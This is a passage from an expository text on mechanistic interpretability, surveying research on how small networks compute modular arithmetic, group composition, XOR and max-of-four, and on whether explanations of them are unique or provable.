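The last two terms raise the scores of 2a and 2b, which are usually wrong, so He and colleagues call the result a "flawed indicator function". In the example with p = 7, the right answer, 2, still scores highest when all three frequencies are added up, with 1.25 against 0.375 for 6 and 5 (the remainders of 2a and 2b) and −0.5 for the rest. The three terms also equal cos w(a + b − c) times the square of the pizza factor, so the pizza's dependence on a − b follows from adding two waves and squaring the total.

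He et al. also explain why networks end up with different frequencies. In each neuron, the frequency that happened to start out largest and best aligned comes to dominate the others during training.

An algorithm of this kind can be hard to see. Earlier researchers had reported that networks for multiplication mod p used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to how they had ordered the numbers. Mod 7, the powers of 3 run 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. To multiply 2 by 6, add their places in this list. 2 is second and 6 is third, so the answer is the fifth entry, 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Ordering the numbers by their places in such a list shows that the network is running a clock.

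### Shuffles instead of sums

Addition mod p is a group, which is roughly a set with a rule for combining any two members and a way to undo each of them. The 120 shuffles of five cards form another group, where doing one shuffle after another has the same effect as a single shuffle. A network that combines two shuffles has 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer on this task and proposed that the networks use a generalized clock. Mathematicians can represent each member of a group by a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that combining two members corresponds to multiplying their matrices. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. For each candidate c, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the numbers on the diagonal.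 This total is largest when c is the right answer, because the matrix that undoes c then exactly undoes the product of the first two. For addition mod p, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2 cos w(a + b − c), twice the clock's score.

In the main network, two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and using only that part of the scores cut the loss by 70%. Removing the products of the more important family from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55. The same pattern appeared in seven groups, though the families varied from one training run to the next.

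Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from a simple case that tracks whether a shuffle is odd or even. Instead, most neurons sorted the shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that send the card in place 1 to place 5.

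Suppose a neuron has to check whether two shuffles in a row will take a card from place 1 to place 5. The first shuffle moves the card to some place m, and the second fills place 5 with the card from some place n. The card ends up in place 5 exactly when m = n. The neuron can check this by adding two numbers:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for m | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
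| Number for n | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If m and n are both 2, the total is 0. If m is 1 and n is 3, the total is 4, and the neuron's activation shows that the card went elsewhere. If m is 3 and n is 1, the total is −4, which ReLU turns into 0, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect this case. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and final places, are enough to identify the combined shuffle.

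Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks. Reversing the signs of both numbers left the accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to 0%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which responds to both positive and negative inputs, lowered the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argued that the matrix account does not predict this improvement. Both teams had all the weights, could run the networks on every input and used well-understood mathematics, but they still disagreed about the algorithm.

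### A guaranteed accuracy

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both accounts were incomplete. Each correctly describes individual neurons, but neither explains how the neurons combine to give the right answer. The matrix account does not explain how ReLU units multiply matrices. The coset account requires the two numbers to cancel when m = n. Many choices of numbers do that, but some also almost cancel when m and n differ, so a network using them would make mistakes.

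Their own account combines the two. For shuffles of five cards, the main matrices act on a four-dimensional space, where they rearrange five evenly spaced arrows just as the shuffle rearranges the cards. The network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of arrows. Because a shuffle only rearranges the arrows, the total over all pairs depends only on how the candidate answer differs from the right one. An idealized network built this way treats all inputs alike, so it is enough to check it on one input.

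Wu and colleagues used this to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each real network:

1. They build an idealized network that follows the account exactly, taking the details from the real weights.
2. They run it on one input to find how far the right answer leads its closest rival. The lead is the same for every input.
3. They calculate from the weights how much the real scores could differ from the idealized ones for each input.
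4. They count the inputs for which the lead is larger than this difference. The real network must be right on all of these.

The guarantee holds even if the account is wrong, because a wrong account just makes the difference in step 3 large and the guaranteed accuracy low.

They trained 100 networks on shuffles of five cards. The guaranteed accuracy was at least 95% for 45 networks and 0% for about half, with an average of 50.4%. Testing every input showed that the actual accuracy averaged 100%. Calculating the guarantee took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every input. A similar calculation based on the coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network.

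On inspection, 45 of the 100 networks did not fit the account, for example because they lacked neurons for some pairs of arrows. Among the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' tests on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results still supported the account. An explanation can therefore pass these tests and still be wrong. A high guarantee is better evidence, since it requires the idealized scores to stay close to the real ones on nearly every input. A guarantee of 0% proves less, and Wu and colleagues accept that they may have been too pessimistic in turning the coset account into a calculation.

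Since then, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) has extended the mathematical study of training from addition mod p to any finite group.

### What the algorithm added

Researchers could tell which function these networks compute without knowing the algorithm. For the mod 113 network, a table of all its answers is enough, whichever account of the mechanism is right.

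Knowing the algorithm lets researchers predict what the table can't tell them, such as what will happen if someone removes a frequency or replaces ReLU with the absolute value. It also lets them see what is going on during training. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at each stage when they kept only its five final frequencies. This measure started improving well before the network did any better on the pairs held back from training, so the network's answers alone would not have revealed the progress. The formula took shape between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training pairs, and accuracy rose suddenly afterwards, as the network shed what it had memorized. But the measure relies on knowing which frequencies the finished network will use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from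 a finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages.

The algorithm also reduces the work of checking, because it breaks the function into parts. If the formula is right, a checker needs to confirm only that each of the 113 embeddings is correctly placed on the circles and that the later layers combine them correctly, instead of trying every pair. For a prime near a million, the checker would examine about a million embeddings instead of a trillion pairs. The work required for the limits that Yip and colleagues derived likewise grows with the number of embeddings, not the number of pairs.

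By the 3/n rule, 10,000 random tests without an error would still allow about 300 million wrong answers among a trillion pairs. The tests give no reason to trust the network on a particular untested pair unless that pair resembles the tested ones in the relevant way. The mechanism shows which resemblance is relevant. The network uses the same weights for every pair, and the trigonometric identities hold for all values of a and b.

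Suppose someone suspects that a large addition network behaves like Kripke's quus and returns 5 for one pair. Under the formula, the right answer outscores 5 on that pair by a known margin, so the rest of the network would have to raise the score of 5 by more than that margin. If a calculation from the weights shows that the rest of the network can never contribute that much, the suspicion is wrong, even though nobody has tested the pair. When a domain is too large to test every input, this kind of argument is the main basis for a claim about all of them.

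The argument depends as much on the limit for the other parts as on the formula. Alex was right about MD5 in the puzzle network but wrong about long inputs, because of layers he had not yet examined. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) states a similar condition for an addition circuit in a language model. The circuit gives reason to trust the model on unseen examples insofar as the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit keeps controlling the output. Ablations can show this only for the inputs on which researchers run them. Wu and colleagues covered every input by calculating a limit, but it was tight enough to guarantee 95% accuracy in fewer than half of the cases, even for networks with a single hidden layer.

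## Can several different algorithms describe the same network equally well?

Two research teams studied the same networks, which compose permutations, and proposed different algorithms for them. Both teams could list every output, so settling such a dispute requires testing the intermediate steps of the computation as well as the outputs.

### Moving one value across

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain one such test with a network that adds three whole numbers, x, y and z. The proposed algorithm first computes S = x + y and then adds z. The proposal also has to say where the network keeps S, for example in a particular group of neurons. The test then goes as follows:

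1. Run the algorithm on a source input, say (4, 5, 6), and note that S is 9.
2. Run the algorithm on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), but set S to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.
3. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations of the chosen neurons. Then run it on (1, 2, 3) with the recorded activations in place of its own.
4. Compare the two outputs. The network passes for this pair of inputs if it also returns 12.

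Moving a value from one run to another in this way is an interchange intervention. A single pair proves little. If the chosen neurons held y + z instead, the network would return 1 + 11, which is also 12. The source (4, 5, 7) separates the two proposals, because x + y then predicts 12 and y + z predicts 13. If the outputs match for every pair of inputs and every variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs that match:

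accuracy = (pairs of base and source with matching outputs) / (all pairs of base and source)

If x, y and z are digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs. For larger domains, researchers test a sample.

Geiger and colleagues applied the test to BERT, a language model they had trained to judge the logical relation between two sentences. The model got 88% of a difficult test set right, and its internal values partly matched those of the algorithm that had produced the labels. A simpler network got 46% right and showed no such match. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same comparison to train networks toward a chosen algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to cover degrees of match and many other methods, including the causal scrubbing that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used on Casper's network.

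A perfect score does not single out one algorithm, even for the two-unit XOR network with A = ReLU(x + y), B = ReLU(x + y − 1) and output A − 2B. Suppose we read its output as 1 if it is at least 0.5 and as 0 otherwise. Three algorithms then match on all 16 pairs of inputs:

| Algorithm | Intermediate values | Where the network keeps them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return 1 if at least one bit is 1 and not both are | "At least one" and "both" | A and B respectively | 100% |
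| Count the ones and return 1 if the count is one | The count | A and B together | 100% |
| Check whether x differs from y and return the result | "x differs from y" | A and B together | 100% |

The last two algorithms pass because the output depends only on A and B. Moving both from the source run makes the network return its answer for the source input, and each algorithm does the same. An algorithm that compares x with y therefore passes, although the network only adds them. The first algorithm passes only because of how we read the output. If we move B from (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0), the network returns 1 − 2 = −1 and the algorithm returns 0, which we read as the same answer. If we compared exact numbers, moving B would give a match on only 10 of the 16 pairs.

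### Counting the explanations of one small network

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the given criteria. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria guarantee a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough to test candidate explanations exhaustively, which they did in two ways.

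The first approach was to find circuits and then interpret them. The researchers ran every possible sub-network with the rest of the network removed, and called it perfect if it still computed XOR without error. They found 85 perfect circuits. For each one, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, where one range of a neuron's activation counts as 0 and another as 1. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average, for a total of about 45,500.

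In the second, they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They tried assigning the intermediate values of only two candidate XOR algorithms to every possible set of neurons. They found 159 mappings with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

All 85 circuits agree with the network on the four pairs of bits, and every interpretation of them describes a way to compute XOR. Someone who can't decide between them still knows exactly which function the network computes on those inputs. The evidence doesn't settle which algorithm the network uses, so the description can meet the conditions of exactness and warrant while its claim to describe the mechanism remains unsupported.

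The counts also overstate the number of different algorithms. Méloux and colleagues list the results for another network of the same size, where 4 of 56 candidate formulas had perfect mappings. One formula amounts to "at least one bit is 1, and not both are", and another to "it is not the case that both bits are 1 or neither is". The two are logically equivalent, and their mappings use the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped. The other two formulas are related in the same way, with a redundant step added. That leaves two formulas that differ by more than relabeling. The mappings also show that either of two first-layer neurons can represent "at least one bit is 1", so the network has this information twice.

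Many of the circuit readings are just as close to each other. In one circuit of the same network, neuron P means "not both bits are 1" and neuron Q means "neither bit is 1". A later neuron computes "P or Q" in one reading and repeats P in another. The two readings agree on every input because P is true whenever Q is. An interchange intervention could distinguish them by taking P from a run on (1, 1) and Q from a run on (0, 0), which makes P false while Q is true.

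A single explanation is rare, even after allowing generously for such duplicates. Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five units. As the layers grew, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The true counts are higher because the researchers had to leave out the densest circuits.

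Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity for each gate. The decline stopped being statistically clear after four gates. Noise in the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the number of readings per circuit from about 2,270 to 16,400.

Méloux and colleagues tested whether the problem is confined to logic gates by training a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. They could not search the whole network, so they searched only its last few layers, using the values that the earlier layers produced for real images. They found 3,209 perfect circuits in those last layers. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, it can be joined to any of these, so the full network has at least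 3,209.

### When the map does the work

So far each variable has had its own neurons, but networks often spread a piece of information across many. Researchers therefore transform a layer's activations before looking for the variables, usually with a rotation, which is a linear map. A method called distributed alignment search finds a suitable rotation by adjusting it gradually, much as training adjusts a network's weights.

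Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible transformation, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for the task then matches the network perfectly, given five assumptions:

- One can list the possible inputs one by one, as one can list all texts.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
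- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm fit into the layers of the network in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the network's input can be identified from its activations. A complicated enough map can look up that input, work out the value of the algorithm's variable, and store it separately. After the value is transferred to another run, the map can choose activations that lead the remaining layers to the algorithm's answer. So the map carries out the algorithm, just as the person at the far end of the bare wires, rather than the wires, computes XOR.

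The assumptions matter because a hidden layer can lose information. In the two-unit XOR network, for example, (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give A = 1 and B = 0. Consider an algorithm that stores x and y separately and then compares them. If we replace the stored x in a run on (0, 1) with the x from (1, 0), the algorithm compares 1 with 1 and returns 0. The network still returns 1 after the corresponding swap, because its hidden activations are the same in both runs. No map, however complicated, can remove this mismatch.

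The theorem also does not put in doubt which function the network computes. It applies only to networks that solve the task, and the algorithms it covers all give the same outputs on the same inputs.

In experiments, Sutter and colleagues even matched algorithms to networks that fail the task. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate value, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a non-linear map, the match was perfect for untrained models of every size, whose weights were random. The algorithm could also be aligned, less accurately, to the two smallest models after training, although they never learned the task.

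A second task gave a similar result. A small network receives four lists of numbers and must output whether the answer to "is the first list equal to the second?" is the same as the answer to "is the third equal to the fourth?". With linear maps, an algorithm that computes both equalities matched well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which suggests that the network has already combined the two answers by then. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even for a network with random weights.

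One remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model tested, the match with a linear map improved during training roughly in step with the model's performance, while a powerful non-linear map gave an almost perfect match throughout. But networks store some information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss it. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may do part of the task.

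Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect that the network stores information linearly. Otherwise, they suggest weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. They borrow this idea from an earlier debate about probes, which are small models trained to read information from activations. Researchers in that debate tried controlling for how much a probe could memorize, or preferring probes with short descriptions, but never agreed on a standard.

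Testing a map on new material is a more promising check. When the researchers fitted a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. A map of any form fails this test if it has learned only what to do with particular names. The same kind of map did well on unseen sentences that used familiar names, so testing on new sentences reveals this problem only if the names are also new.

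### A dormant pathway

Even a linear map can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that returns its input unchanged. For input x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is

0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x

The third unit carries the signal. The first also holds x but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is always 0.

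Suppose we run the network on 1 but replace one of its hidden values with the value from a run on 5. If we replace the third unit, the output changes from 1 to 5, as expected. Now suppose we instead replace the value along the direction that combines the first two units equally. Their sum is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, so we add 4, split evenly between them. The hidden units become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This intervention also produces the expected output, even though the first unit has no effect on the output and the second never varies in normal use. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

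They found a similar case in GPT-2, an early language model. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John and breaks off just as John is giving milk to someone, the model continues with "Mary". Earlier research had found that one layer contributes little to this task, but distributed alignment search still found a direction in that layer that seemed to represent which name came first. The table shows what happened when they moved different values between sentences with the names in opposite orders. A fall of 100% would leave the model with no preference between the names on average.

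| Values moved across | Fall in the model's preference for the right name | Share of answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction in the residual stream, the running total that the layers add to | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Moving one direction thus had a larger effect than moving the whole layer that contains it, and most of that effect depended on a part disconnected from the output. In a similar check, the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect.

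Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that good explanations also fail the check. In the three-unit network, they removed the disconnected part of the third unit's direction, which everybody accepts as a good explanation. Moving what remained changed the output from 1 to only 1.8, not 5, so the accepted direction lost 80% of its effect. By the same calculation, the disputed direction loses 60%. These losses depend on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length, as Wu and colleagues did. If we stretch it back to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of the intervention requires, both directions change the output to 5, so the check does not favor the accepted direction at either length.

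Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their small example, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the directions' roles. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix separate parts of the model. Wu and colleagues also consider 4.2% too low to count as finding anything, compared with about 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a part that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone, since several parts may contribute.

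The evidence from GPT-2 is harder to dismiss than the small example, because it includes the finding that the whole layer has no such effect. An account that gives the dormant pathway a role describes how the model behaves under intervention, not how it processes ordinary text. Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output.

### Accepting several explanations, or asking more of each

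Some philosophers see no problem in having several explanations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without asking which level is the real one. Williams and colleagues think researchers should likewise judge a division of a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

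Two different descriptions can both be true if they are at different levels. "Count the ones, then check whether the count is one" is a coarser description of the XOR network than "compute A and B, then subtract 2B from A", and both can be true. This helps less with the results of Méloux and colleagues, who deliberately kept the level and aim of the explanation fixed. If one account places "at least one bit is 1" in the first neuron and another places it only in the third, they give conflicting descriptions of the same neurons. They can both be right only if both neurons carry the information, and then each account is incomplete.

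Others would demand more of an explanation. One option is to choose the smallest circuit, but in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, this still left more than one explanation. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it has one more node than a completely different one. They find it more promising to require that an explanation cover every internal state of the network, and that researchers give a reason for anything left out. For the two-unit XOR network, this would rule out the algorithm that checks whether x differs from y, if the explanation had to give A and B separate roles. If a network had two copies of the same information, an explanation would have to mention both.

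### Seventy-five circuits for one task

The differences between circuits may also be less important than they look. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues studied this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had five tokens, then a target token, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first five again, and the model had to repeat the target. They made four sets of prompts from tokens of different frequency, from rare to very common, and a fifth from a mixture. To extract a circuit, they deleted connections one by one when this had little effect on the output. They did this three times for each model and set, with fresh prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

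In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits came from the extraction, not from the frequency of the tokens. Circuits from different frequency bands looked specialized because they had on average only 37% of their combined connections in common, but circuits from the same band had only 38.5% in common.

To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers took the core of connections shared by all five sets, added those found for only one set, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on the other sets was 81% to 97% as large as on the set the added connections came from. In the four larger models, connections that appeared for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the accuracy missing from the core. The core contained many attention heads known from a two-step copying procedure, in which some heads record which token came before and others find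 an earlier match and copy what followed it.

An interchange intervention supported the same conclusion. In the four larger models, moving activations from a run on one band into a run on another made the model return the source run's target at least 94% of the time. This rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points when both prompts came from the same band.

Such a negative result is informative only if the method can detect real differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorized table after another. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different parts for the two procedures. The circuits for the two procedures shared 21% of their connections, whereas repeated extractions for the same procedure shared 79%, and connections specific to one procedure gave no benefit on the other. The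 method can thus distinguish two mechanisms when a model has them. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement found the same broad transfer between frequency bands as in the copying task.

The study gives good evidence that different circuits can share the same mechanism. However, it covers only one family of models and two simple tasks, and its method treats a connection the same way at every position in the text, so it could miss differences between positions. The study also does not show that the shared mechanism has only one correct description as an algorithm. Researchers could still interpret the neurons in the shared core in several ways, as Méloux and colleagues did with their XOR circuits.

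### Predictions outside the tested inputs

Two descriptions that match a network on the four pairs of bits may differ on other inputs. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two XOR networks. One is the two-unit network, which adds its inputs, and the other compares them by computing |x − y|. As before, we read an output of at least 0.5 as 1 and anything lower as 0.

| Input | Adding circuit alone | Comparing circuit alone | Whole network |
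|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each circuit gives the right answer for all four pairs of bits, and the network still does so if either circuit is removed. The network's output reads as 1 at both (3, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), but the adding circuit's output reads as 0 at (3, 0), and the comparing circuit's reads as 0 at (0.5, 0.5). Someone who had found only one of the circuits would therefore make a wrong prediction at one of these inputs. The complete description is that the network runs both circuits and adds their results.

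Rival explanations predict the same outputs over the wider domain if they are two ways of writing the same formula, or if each matches the network exactly over that domain. If they predict different outputs for an input, running the network on that input shows that at least one of them is wrong. Some explanations, such as a formula made of AND and OR, make no prediction for the input (3, 0).

In the largest Pythia model, circuits extracted with rarer tokens gave the right answer for 92.1% of prompts with common tokens, but circuits extracted with common tokens were right for only 71.7% of prompts with rarer ones. The full model was right for at least 92.9% of prompts in every frequency band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the rare-token circuits being larger. Even if the model copies rare and common tokens by the same mechanism, a circuit found with common tokens does not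 reliably predict the model's answers on rare ones.

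## Can an explanation be shown to hold for every input?

Causal tests cover only the inputs they are run on, but a mathematical proof can cover the rest. If a network has finitely many inputs, running it on all of them is a proof, but this usually takes too long and doesn't use an explanation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use an explanation of how a network works to shorten the proof.

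### Finding the largest of four numbers

In one study, 151 small transformers were each trained from a different random start to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The networks have a single attention step and no ReLU units. There are 64⁴ possible inputs (about 16.8 million), few enough to check them all, and the networks' accuracy over all inputs averages 99.92%.

The model gives larger numbers more attention, and each increase of 1 multiplies a number's share by about 3.4. For the input (40, 43, 38, 42), about 76% of the attention goes to 43, 22% to 42 and 2% to the other two together. Copying a number raises its score as an answer, so 43 gets the highest score. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and about 0.01% of inputs consist entirely of such numbers.

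Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation from the network's weights. The argument shows that, for any weights, the calculation never gives more than the true accuracy. Running it on a particular network therefore gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Since the argument is short, the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. For any part of the network that the explanation leaves out, the calculation replaces the unexplained value with whichever value would lower accuracy the most, instead of with zero or an average. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation.

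One of the proofs relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average. In the input (10, 20, 50, 30), for example, a mixture of 10 and 20 cannot push the network toward a wrong answer more than the worse of the two could on its own. So, roughly speaking, it is enough to check, for each pair of largest and last numbers, the inputs whose remaining places all hold one other number. The number of cases is then on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴. Even shorter proofs use the fact that numbers much smaller than the largest get very little attention, so they treat all of these numbers together and assume the worst about them.

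| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers ("cubic") | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also treat much smaller numbers together ("sub-cubic") | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without a trick for adding two parts of the network | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Sub-cubic, with simple approximations to two of the network's matrices | 61.0% | 2 million |
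| The same, with only a general-purpose limit on the approximation error | 0.0003% | 4 million |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than checking every input and loses less than five percentage points. Making it another 16 times shorter loses 25 more points.

The trick for adding two parts shows how understanding a network can improve a guarantee. Suppose one part contributes 0 to the right answer's lead on some inputs and 10 on the rest, while another part does the reverse. The total is always 10, but adding the two separate minimums gives 0. If we know that both parts depend on the same number in the input, we can move the second part's average for each value of that number into the first part before taking the minimums. They then add up to 10, the true total. In the networks, this raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

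These guarantees also provide information about which function a network computes. In the cubic proof, the calculation either certifies that the network is right on an input or counts the input as wrong. A guarantee of 95.3% means that the network certainly returns the largest number on about 16 million inputs. The proof doesn't establish the output for the other 790,000 or so, though the network is in fact right on nearly all of them. The description "it returns the largest number" thus meets the conditions of exactness and warrant on the certified inputs, but someone still has to run the network on the others.

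To measure how much understanding goes into each proof, Gross and colleagues counted the numbers still needed to describe the network's behavior completely, given what the proof assumes about its structure. Checking every input assumes nothing, so it leaves 64 scores for each of 2²⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴ and the shorter ones 2¹² or 2¹³. Guarantees tended to be higher for networks that fitted the explanation better, even among proofs of the same length. For the kind of proof with the clearest trend, the fit explained 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

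### Small errors that add up

The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying four matrices. Each matrix is a simple pattern plus a small remainder that looks like noise. When Gross and colleagues multiplied the matrices, the remainder in the product was also small. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the remainders combined in the worst possible way, their upper limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

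Suppose a score contains 10,000 unexplained contributions, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are unrelated, the total will typically be about 1 in size, but it will be 100 in size if they all have the same sign. Someone writing a proof has to allow for 100 unless they can rule it out, and the only way to do that may be to add up all the contributions.

The networks that find the largest of four numbers are small enough that multiplying out their matrices is practical. In larger networks, this could require the computation that the explanation was supposed to avoid. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. They also acknowledge that their proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

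*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) later presented the method as a way to test any causal explanation of a network, because a more accurate explanation gives a tighter guarantee and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. However, a low guarantee may result from the calculation rather than the explanation, as with the networks that combine shuffles.

### What an interpretation has to get right

Even without a proof that an explanation holds for every input, researchers can agree on what it must get right and check it on a sample of inputs. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, argue that there is no agreed standard for judging claims about a network's algorithm. They propose a set of axioms and try them out on a transformer that solves logic problems.

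The problem, 2-SAT, is like 3SAT except that each bracket has two entries, which makes it solvable in polynomial time. For example,

(a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b)

has no solution, because each of the four ways of setting a and b makes one bracket false. Palumbo and colleagues used formulas with ten brackets and up to five variables. The network had to output whether a formula has a solution, and it was right for 99.76% of test formulas.

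Palumbo and colleagues' explanation is a program with the same broad steps as the network. The first layer parses the formula, collecting the two entries of each bracket at the position of the second entry. The second layer then tries different settings of the variables, of which there are only 32, to determine whether a solution exists. The researchers could identify the parsing from the attention patterns, but these weren't enough to interpret the second layer, so they used automatically learned decision trees for that.

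To compare the program with the network, one needs a translation from activations into symbols, such as "this bracket is (a or not b)", and another from symbols back into activations. The four axioms that Palumbo and colleagues test are these:

| Axiom | Procedure | What should match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Run the program and the network from the start to a given step | The program's symbols and those read from the network |
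| Component equivalence | Read the symbols from the network just before a step and run only that step of the program | The program's result and the symbols read from the network just after the step |
| Prefix replaceability | Run the program up to a given step, translate its symbols into activations, and let the network finish | The final output and the network's usual output |
| Component replaceability | Replace only one step of the network with the program's version | The final output and the network's usual output |

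Each match must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs drawn from a stated distribution, where ε is the permitted error rate.

Checking the steps one at a time is not enough, because their errors can accumulate. If a program has ten steps and each goes wrong on a different 1% of inputs, the whole program can go wrong on 10% of them. Palumbo and colleagues point out that Nanda and colleagues' study of addition mod 113 compared and replaced single components but did not test longer chains of them. This leaves some doubt about the proposed mechanism as a whole.

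The 2-SAT network has too many possible inputs to check them all, since ten brackets with two entries each, and ten possible entries, allow up to 10²⁰ strings. Palumbo and colleagues' evidence that their interpretation satisfies the axioms is instead drawn from a test set of 80,000 formulas. By the 3/n rule, even a perfect score on all of them would only show that the error rate is below about 0.004% for formulas generated in the same way.

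The axioms can also be too easy to satisfy. If we treat the whole network as a single step, they test little more than its outputs. These four axioms don't limit how complicated the translations may be, and a complicated enough translation can carry out the algorithm itself, as Sutter and colleagues showed for causal tests. Palumbo and colleagues consider their axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

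### Estimates instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, concluded from that work that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to rule out every unlucky interaction between a network's parts, and that it is often very hard to prove that something has no pattern. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimals of π are 0s, but treating the digits as random gives that estimate. ARC wants to reason about networks in the same way, by assuming that their parts are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and revising the estimate when someone does.

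ARC made such an estimate for a largest-of-four network. The estimate roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. It was much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees were, but unlike them, it could be wrong.

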